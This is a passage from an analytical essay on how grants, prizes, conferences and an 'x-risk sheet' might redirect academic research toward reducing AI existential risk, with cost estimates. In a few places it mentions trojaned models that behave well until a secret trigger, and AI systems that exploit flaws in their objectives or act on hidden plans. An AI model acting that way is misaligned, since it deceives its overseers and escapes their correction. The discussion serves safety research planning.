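*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* takes an approach in between. It asks researchers to work out how a paper bears on existential risk, but doesn't ask them to believe that an existential catastrophe is likely. It mentions that some current estimates of the probability over the next century are in single-digit percentages.

They start with an equation from ordinary safety engineering:

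**risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability**

A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, work on alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. The equation is only a rough guide, because the multiplication sign just means that the factors interact.

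They also explain why someone worried about existential risk should keep going after an ordinary engineer would stop. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of "nines" of reliability is:

**k = −log₁₀(1 − p)**

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. For most products, some level of reliability is good enough. But humanity could not recover from even one existential catastrophe, and each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, so adding nines stays valuable. A researcher who has never thought about extinction could learn this from a page of arithmetic, and it addresses one of the main ways research loses value when it is done without concern for existential risk.

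The practical part is the "x-risk sheet", a form with 15 questions for authors to answer about their own paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The paper trains a neural network on the worst changes to a picture that an attacker can find within a fixed limit. Some of their answers, in summary:

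| What the sheet asks | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? | An advanced system will look for flaws in the objective it is trying to satisfy, and a robust objective has fewer flaws to find |
| Which indirect factors does it affect? | Cheaper safety features, monitoring tools that resist attack, and a metric that helps build the field |
| In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | An AI with power over many people finds a way to score well without doing what they want |
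| Does it trade off against capability or profit? | Yes, because it costs more to train and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures |
| Why does it improve safety more than capability? | It makes systems harder to attack while making them slightly less capable |
| How might it hasten capabilities or the risk itself? | Related training methods have improved some language models, though probably with little more to gain |

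Other questions are whether the result is fragile, whether the method depends on human reliability, and whether the skill in question correlates with general intelligence. A separate recommendation is to report a method's effects on both safety and general capability. Ren and colleagues, including both men, later did this for whole benchmarks in *Safetywashing*.

Completing the sheet makes academics consider existential risk at least once, which could spare insiders from explaining the relevance of work by academics who never have. The question about trade-offs may also prompt a useful experiment, since an author who has to say whether a method lowers accuracy will probably measure the effect.

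But Hendrycks and Mazeika's example can't show that the questions change research, because Madry and colleagues had finished their paper years before other people filled in the form for them. The answers show that insiders can connect good academic work to existential risk, which almost nobody disputes.

It may also be too easy to find a link between a project and existential risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, includes a completed x-risk sheet. The research trains models to predict world events, which is supposed to help institutions make better decisions. Better decisions should make conflict less likely, which should slow the development of AI weapons. If each of four such steps had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance.

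Hendrycks and Mazeika defend this kind of indirect reasoning because accidents in complex systems often have several causes, and an organisation's safety culture can matter more than any one fault. That is true of accidents, but an author who wants a paper to look relevant can use the same defence for almost anything. According to the sheet's instructions, no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant. A fair test would be to give the sheet to half of a group of authors before they began their experiments, and see whether independent judges could tell from the finished papers who had received it. Workshop organisers have instead offered awards for such analyses, which makes it hard to tell the effect of the questions from the effect of the money.

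### When a restated problem drifts

A restatement works by replacing a vague problem with one whose solutions people can score. Researchers then try to raise the score, and those who don't know the original purpose have no reason to notice when a higher score no longer serves it.

This may have happened with adversarial robustness. Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change a picture, which gives everyone the same well-defined task. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a powerful AI system looking for flaws in its objective would not be bound by any such limit, and its attacks could be large, obvious and of a kind nobody had foreseen. In their sheet for the paper by Madry and colleagues, they admit that this way of measuring changes may be irrelevant to the problem they care about, though they hope the training method will still be useful. A doctoral student could spend four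 years improving the standard score without learning whether the method is useful for that problem.

Work on truthfulness turns into work on capabilities even more easily. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and lies about five of them, so it gives 55 true answers. A larger model knows 90 and lies about ten, so it gives 80. The larger model scores much better on truthfulness although it lies twice as often. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and researchers who want to improve safety should work on calibration and honesty. They also warn that research on "human values" often models what users prefer in a summary or an answer. Users prefer smarter models, so progress on such preferences can simply mean more capable AI.

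Some restatements, such as trojan detection, stay closer to their purpose. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only in response to a secret trigger. Detecting trojans is a well-defined task, and Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as a small-scale version of the case they fear, in which a system behaves well until it can act on other plans. The earlier doubt about planted aims applies here too.

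How much drift matters depends on how much of the loss comes from the choice of topic and how much from the work done on it. In the earlier illustration of an 80% discount, academics chose topics 40% as relevant as insiders did and were half as useful within a topic. If a restated problem leads academics to a topic as relevant as the insiders' but doesn't change how they work, each one who takes it up is worth 0.5 of an insider. Among 100 academics, 40 would have to take it up to raise the total from 20 to 32, the same gain as fully persuading 15. If drift then halves their usefulness within the topic, each is worth only 0.25, and the total cannot exceed 25 even if all 100 take it up.

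This comparison doesn't account for how many researchers each approach reaches. A well-written paper that restates the problem can reach thousands, while an interview reaches one. Insiders can also limit the drift by updating the task as they learn more, which would mean maintaining a benchmark and eventually retiring it.

### Leaving the motive out

Restatements can also reduce trust. A student who chose to work on honest AI because she wanted reliable software might later read Hendrycks's explanation that the paper had played down existential risk for the sake of readers like her. She might not mind, since the work is just as useful for her purpose, but she might also wonder what else insiders had left out and see their next list of problems as an attempt to recruit her.

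No study has measured which reaction is more common. The danger is probably greatest where the public reason is weak. There are two good reasons to write a paper on defence against cyberattacks, and giving only one misleads nobody about its value. But if insiders promoted power aversion as a way to improve customer service, academics would be right to feel deceived when they learned the real reason.

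A paper can state its motivations briefly and still be useful to readers who don't share them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned the debate about superintelligence in its introduction and then set it aside, so interested readers could follow it up while others went on to the paper's cleaning robot examples. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave both of their reasons for learning from human feedback within a few lines. When a paper does this, an academic can learn from it why a problem matters to insiders, which helps her notice if the benchmark starts to drift away from that problem.

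## Whether grants, prizes and publication venues can redirect academic work

Another explanation of existential risk does little for a researcher who already takes it seriously but needs a paper by spring. She needs funding for a slower experiment, a conference that will publish it and a hiring committee that will give her credit for it. Funders can provide the money and try to influence conferences and hiring committees. Their results depend on how much it costs to move a researcher to a new topic, how good her work on that topic is, and whether she has changed her research or only how she describes it.

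### The price of a new topic

The most careful estimate of the cost comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let scientists propose their own projects, but they also issue calls that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these calls to find out how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work. He measured how far a scientist's earlier abstracts shared the wording of a call, then looked at who applied. In the simplified version that Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, teaches to other economists:

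**probability of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money on offer + d × expected number of rivals**

Competitors need their own term because a larger sum attracts more of them, which deters some scientists from applying. An estimate that ignores competitors makes scientists look much less responsive to money than they are. Dividing b by c gives the extra money needed to make a scientist as willing to apply for a call one unit further from her own work as for the closer one.

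Similarity to a call mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that 10% more money buys a change of about 1% in similarity, an elasticity of about 0.1.

According to the abstract of Myers's working paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, an extra $1 million a year. A year later, in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) put the price of a 30% change at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH gives in any of its common grants. In an example of such a change from Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), someone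 developing a vaccine against one virus switches to another virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. The grants typically last four years, so $1 million a year is consistent with $4 million in total. However, Dinerstein also gives a premium of only 65%, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, so the exact price is doubtful.

Myers also checked what the winners did with the money. As in the study that linked NIH grants to patents, budget limits let him compare winners with equally good applicants who missed out. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. In 2019 he wrote that both effects fade after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he said that the changes of direction persist. A funder would want to know which is right, because a grant might move a researcher into alignment for four or five years or for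 the rest of a career.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

Getting AI researchers to change topic probably costs less than getting medical researchers to do so. A medical laboratory may need new animals, equipment and permits, whereas a machine-learning group can often use the same computers and much of the same code. The rapid spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that many researchers change topic quickly when a method becomes standard practice. But the cost still depends on how different the new topic is from the old one. Someone who studies hostile inputs to image classifiers can move to attacks on language models fairly easily, but would have to learn a different kind of mathematics to work on agent foundations.

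The motivation discount determines how much a funder should be willing to pay to redirect academics. Suppose an extra $1 million a year could either redirect a laboratory of five people who would otherwise do nothing useful against existential risk, or employ two insiders. Redirecting the laboratory is better only if each member is worth more than two fifths of an insider, which means a discount below 60%. At an 80% discount, the whole laboratory is worth one insider, so redirecting it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $500,000 a year. At 98%, the limit is $50,000.

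Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change direction. Grants nearly always pay for results, so a researcher must learn a new subject while publishing in it. An alignment funder could instead pay for a year of study with no paper expected. Wentworth, who thinks the hard problems take years of technical preparation, would presumably find that more useful than a larger prize for quick results.

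Longer grants might also help, though perhaps not researchers without tenure, who need them most. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics in a national survey how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on the other respondents. Both longer and larger grants reduced the emphasis on speed. These answers describe intentions, but the pattern is plausible, because a postdoc with a five-year grant still has to find a job when it ends, and hiring committees will still look at her papers.

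### Worse results after a move

A researcher who changes topic may also do less successful work for a while. *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025) found that the impact of new work falls as researchers move further from their previous work. An outside referee of an earlier version (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025) praised the data and the method's wide applicability, but thought the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern. The referee also wanted more attention to the benefits of changing topic.

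Lower impact can mean that newcomers do worse research, or that readers in the new field don't know them and cite them less. Either way, researchers who move get less of the recognition their next job depends on, which may be one reason why Myers found moves so expensive. For reducing existential risk, only the quality of the research matters. Scientists whose earlier work had stalled may also have been more likely to move, in which case part of the penalty predated the change of topic.

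If newcomers do worse work, the effect of inexperience could be mistaken for the effect of motive. Suppose that every outsider in alignment is new to it, every insider has worked in it for years, and newcomers' work is worth half as much. Comparing the two groups would then give a discount of 50% even if motive made no difference. A few years of practice would remove that discount, but explaining existential risk to the outsiders would not.

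### New work or new words

Applicants can also make their research look closer to a funding call by rewording its description. Myers's measure depends on wording, so it cannot fully distinguish a laboratory that changed its experiments from one that only borrowed the call's vocabulary. We would expect the effect to fade when the grant ends whether laboratories had temporarily changed topic or only relabelled their work.

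The temptation to relabel research to win funding is probably greater in AI safety than in medicine. A team funded to research brain tumours in children has to study them, whereas "alignment" can describe almost any attempt to make a chatbot follow instructions. Such labels can also mislead the classifiers that count safety papers by title and abstract, so some of the growth since 2019 may be familiar research under a new name.

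A funder could test whether its grants change the research or only the wording by showing experts the methods and results from papers that winners wrote before and after their grants, and asking which set is more useful for alignment. If the experts saw no difference, the grants would have changed only the wording. A change in wording can still be useful. The 2002 paper on value alignment that Critch rediscovered might have reached insiders earlier if they had recognised it as work on their problem.

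### What happens to a topic after a prize

A prize can influence people who never receive any of the money. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected 405 prizes, which committees had awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked them to topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in each of the previous ten years. They then compared the topics' later growth:

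**Δ = log(prizewinning topic) − log(average of its five matches)**

For the number of papers, Δ was 0.335 after ten years, which means the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches (e^0.335 ≈ 1.40). They also attracted 37% more newcomers and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists, and 55% more of the people already working on them stayed. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time.

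Research funding did not seem to explain why prizewinning topics grew. In a subsample of 2,853 topics with NIH funding, prizewinning topics had no more of that funding before the prize than the topics they were matched with, and the amount did not rise afterwards. Growth was larger when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*, Uzzi suggests that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom.

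Jin and colleagues have good reason to describe the relationship as non-causal. Prize committees consist of experts, who may notice that a topic is about to grow before the number of papers rises. Matching topics by past growth cannot correct for what the committee knew, so the 40% is probably too high an estimate of the prizes' own effect.

Even if the estimate were correct, a 40% increase would add few papers on a topic that hardly exists. By 2026, the three big machine-learning conferences had accepted nine papers on control and 27 on agent foundations, so the increase would be about four and eleven papers, respectively. Most of the prizes in the study were also well known, and a new award would first have to earn its reputation.

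There seems to be room for a prestigious alignment prize. Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, screened about 2,700 international prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious. Half of these began after 1980 and a third after 2000, so new prizes can become prestigious. Computer science has few top prizes for its size, unlike physics and mathematics. A respected award for alignment might therefore attract more notice than another award in physics would. But the entrants it attracted would be pursuing recognition and would follow the judges' idea of good work, whether or not that work helped reduce existential risk.

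### The Center for AI Safety's model

Only one serious attempt puts several ways of redirecting AI researchers on the same scale. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares a contest, a social event and a workshop with paying researchers directly. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. The Center adjusts for anyone or anything that differs:

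**research years per person = role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt**

The integral runs over 60 years from the start of the programme. A research scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or doctoral student 0.1. Adversarial robustness has a relevance of 1, trojans 10, power aversion 100, and topics the Center considers of little use to safety 0.

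In its simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of moving from a useless topic to adversarial robustness for the rest of a 60-year career. Before other adjustments, the benefit is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 research years, or 600 research years per $1 million. Small changes in many careers can therefore add up to a lot if they last.

The contest was the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at a leading machine-learning conference. The Center assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered had already spent half of their research time on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance was 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. Afterwards, 2% of their research moved to trojans, which raised the average to 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.15. The gain is only 0.1 because half of the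 research that moved was already on trojans.

The table gives the Center's results, then applies two of the discounts from 2020, which are not in the model. It assumes that funders who pay scientists directly choose insiders, so the discount applies only to people the other programmes reach.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million | With an 80% discount | With a 98% discount |
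|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 78 | 8 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 5,800 | 580 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 660 | 66 |
| Imaginary prize for power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 | 1,980 | 198 |
| A talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| A talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

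The Center weighted research by topic but not by motive, so it valued an hour on trojans the same whether the researcher feared a deceptive system or wanted to win the contest. If work done without concern for existential risk is discounted by 80%, the contest falls from more than twice the scientist's value per dollar to less than half. At 98%, the workshop also falls below the scientist. The social event stays above the scientist in every column, but its figure is the hardest to believe.

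The Center's estimate of about $15 per participant implies that some 350 people attended. A gain of 150 research years would therefore mean that each guest added, on average, about 0.43 of a year, or five months of a scientist's work on adversarial robustness, by attending. The high weight for professors explains some of this, and a chance meeting can start a collaboration, but nobody checked whether the guests' research changed afterward. The event would also be hard to expand, since the number of interested people at a conference is limited.

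The contest's result depends just as heavily on the 2% shift. Leaving aside work done during the contest, the benefit is proportional to the shift, and the contest does better than hiring the scientist only if more than about 0.9% of entrants' research moves. No opinion survey could distinguish 0.9% from 2%. The choice of topic matters even more. From the same starting average of 5.05, moving 2% of research to power aversion would add 0.02 × (100 − 5.05), or 1.9, which is about 19 times the gain from trojans. The Center's two results, 490 and 26, have almost exactly the same ratio.

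The Center acknowledges these weaknesses, calling its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and explaining that most came second-hand after a moment's thought. It estimated the shifts in topic by asking practitioners what they believed, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It recommends that future evaluations compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Until someone does this, the model is useful mainly for identifying which assumptions most affect its results.

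### Awards for writing about existential risk

The workshop spent $100,000 of its $110,000 budget on awards. Some went to researchers who added an existential-risk analysis to their papers, an exercise that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed. The Center did not expect this to make the submitted papers much more relevant, since people would have worked on similar topics anyway, but it thought the exercise could plausibly change slightly what they worked on next.

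An award of this kind pays for something that researchers can do well by merely relabelling their work. A researcher can finish her experiments, add the appendix in an afternoon and return to her old topic. She may learn something from writing it, but the organisers can't tell from the appendix whether she did. It would be safer to ask for a short analysis before the experiments and reward researchers who changed their experimental design because of it.

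The awards also seem not to have been the most productive part of the workshop. The Center estimates that with $75,000 less award money, the workshop would have produced 250 research years instead of 360. The last $75,000 therefore added 110 research years, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half of the workshop's average.

### Grant programmes for academics

Funders have spent far more on grants than on contests. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran an early grant competition, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Expert reviewers chose 37 projects from about 300 applications, and these received about $7 million in total. The call asked for research that would make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable, but applicants did not have to argue that their work would prevent extinction.

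The average grant was about $190,000. At Myers's figure of $4 million for a modest change of direction, the entire $7 million would have moved fewer than two medical laboratories. Either AI researchers cost much less to move, or most of the winners were already working close to the topics the institute wanted. In the second case, the grants may have helped them do more of what they already did without redirecting them, which is still valuable if they were doing the right work.

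In 2023, the US National Science Foundation started the roughly $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the risk-motivated field. Applicants had to explain how they would provide evidence that a whole system was safe, and the call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance. That exclusion addresses much the same problem that Ren and colleagues later found in safety benchmarks, and academics can satisfy it without having any opinion about existential risk.

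Two funding calls in 2025 were more closely tied to alignment. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, with computing time for some projects. It invited people from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Both funders decided which problems were relevant and published a list, so a mathematician could work on the one she knew how to approach. This leaves the judgement about existential risk to the evaluator, as the content view says it should.

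None of these four programmes seems to have published a comparison, of the kind Myers made, between winners and applicants who narrowly missed. Such a comparison would be possible even for the 2015 grants, though the numbers are small. If 40% of the 37 winners and 20% of the next 37 applicants were still working on safety five years later, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 37 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 37), or about 10 percentage points, so even a doubling would be on the edge of statistical significance. Funders would learn more by pooling their records, or by choosing at random among proposals that reviewers rate about equally.

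### What conferences will publish

Grants and prizes compete with what conferences already reward. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, who admitted to having little data, wrote that a serious AI venue will rarely take a paper unless it demonstrates that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon. The commenter expected new safety money to go to making present systems obey their trainers when users try to subvert them, to responsible use, and to the kind of hazard analysis done on aircraft. The commenter could not imagine how anyone would publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous system with everyone's interests to fill a dissertation.

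Conference papers up to 2026 partly support this. Venues now accept safety research much more readily, and only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a visible tie to a tracked organisation or funder. But most of the growth is in topics with measurable results. Conference organisers could change this by creating a track whose own referees judge whether a paper clearly states an unsolved problem or shows that a popular method fails. That would help students only if hiring committees counted such papers.

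Another commenter predicted that most academic safety work would be unimportant to alignment, and some of it harmful, but that 0.05% could be critical. That would be about 28 of the roughly 56,000 articles implied by ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024. The commenter wanted insiders to build better ways of finding the critical papers, and to stop funding projects that could easily win ordinary grants, which would leave more money for research that no conference would accept.

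If insiders fund only unfashionable projects, the researchers they fund will find it harder to get academic jobs, and the field will lose some of the professors who might have trained its next students. An academic who wins an ordinary grant for adversarial robustness and spends part of her time on less fashionable work may do more good than either a conventional colleague or an insider without an academic job.

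### Paying for results afterwards

In the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky sees a little more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums to anyone who has already produced good work than in advance grants. The funder would judge the finished work instead of people, proposals and motives. A professor who has never thought about extinction could win, and relabelling her work as safety research would not help her if the judges read beyond the introduction.

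Promising a prize moves the risk from the funder to the researcher. Suppose an attempt on a hard problem costs $200,000 and has a one in 20 chance of success. The prize must be at least $4 million for the attempt to break even on average, and 19 out of 20 people who try will lose their money. A tenured professor with a salary and doctoral students can afford the attempt, but a postdoc can't, and Myers and Tham's survey suggests that people in that position are reluctant to take risks even with a long grant. A postdoc would need an investor to pay the costs in return for a share of any prize, and the investor would then have to predict who will do good work.

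Researchers also have to believe that the funder will still exist and be able and willing to pay when they finish. A foundation could put the money in a trust, name the judges in advance and publish examples of past work that would have qualified. It would be harder to promise that the judges will be right. Waiting helps only if it becomes clearer over time which results were good.

Suppose a large prize attracts 1,000 entries, ten of them useful. Judges who recognise 80% of the useful entries and mistakenly approve 1% of the useless ones would approve eight good entries and about ten bad ones. More than half of the money would go to work that doesn't help, and later researchers would model their work on the winners. With advance grants, a funder can at least stop paying after a year or two if a project disappoints.

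Prizes therefore suit problems whose answers anyone can check, such as writing a proof that meets a given specification or finding aims planted in models the entrants have never seen. The funder's ignorance does little harm in these cases. For the hardest problems, the real test of a solution is whether it works on a system more capable than its makers, and it may be too late to award a prize by the time that test shows which entry deserved it.

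### Whether the results would arrive in time

Leech said that his conclusion about academia depends on how soon very capable AI arrives, because academics need time to take up a problem and then to solve it. In the study by Jin and colleagues, prizewinning topics were ahead of matched topics by 17–30% after five years, depending on the measure, and by 25–55% after ten. Even the applied research in Project Hindsight often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon.

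For illustration, suppose that it takes a year to choose the winners of a call, that they then produce results evenly over four years, and that each result needs some time to come into use. The share of their results that developers can use depends on how long after the call a dangerous system appears:

| Years from the call to a dangerous system | Share in use if uptake takes one year | Share in use if uptake takes five years |
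|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 75% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

AI methods can spread much faster than missile parts, so the middle column is probably more accurate for techniques that improve a product. The slower column may be more accurate for work that brings no profit and that insiders have to discover, check and persuade a company to adopt.

Forecasts cover this whole range and go far beyond it. The 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey would leave time for several generations of doctoral students, but many of the estimates Häggström described in 2024 were under ten years. Under a three-year forecast, a new doctoral programme would produce almost nothing in time, so a funder should prefer people who already know the problem or can begin useful work within months.

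The Center valued research 20% less for each year it was delayed, mainly because a researcher can influence a field more while it is small. Research done five years from now is therefore worth about a third (0.8^5) as much as research done today, and research done ten years from now is worth about a ninth as much.

Short forecasts especially weaken the case for the cheap events, whose benefits come from slight changes that last for much of a career. A scientist on a one-year contract, by contrast, does all her work in the first year. If a steady benefit begins at once but stops mattering after three years, about half of its discounted value (1 − 0.8^3) remains. That would reduce the estimate for the trojan contest from 390 research years per $1 million to roughly 190, barely more than the 170 for hiring a scientist directly, even before any discount for motivation.
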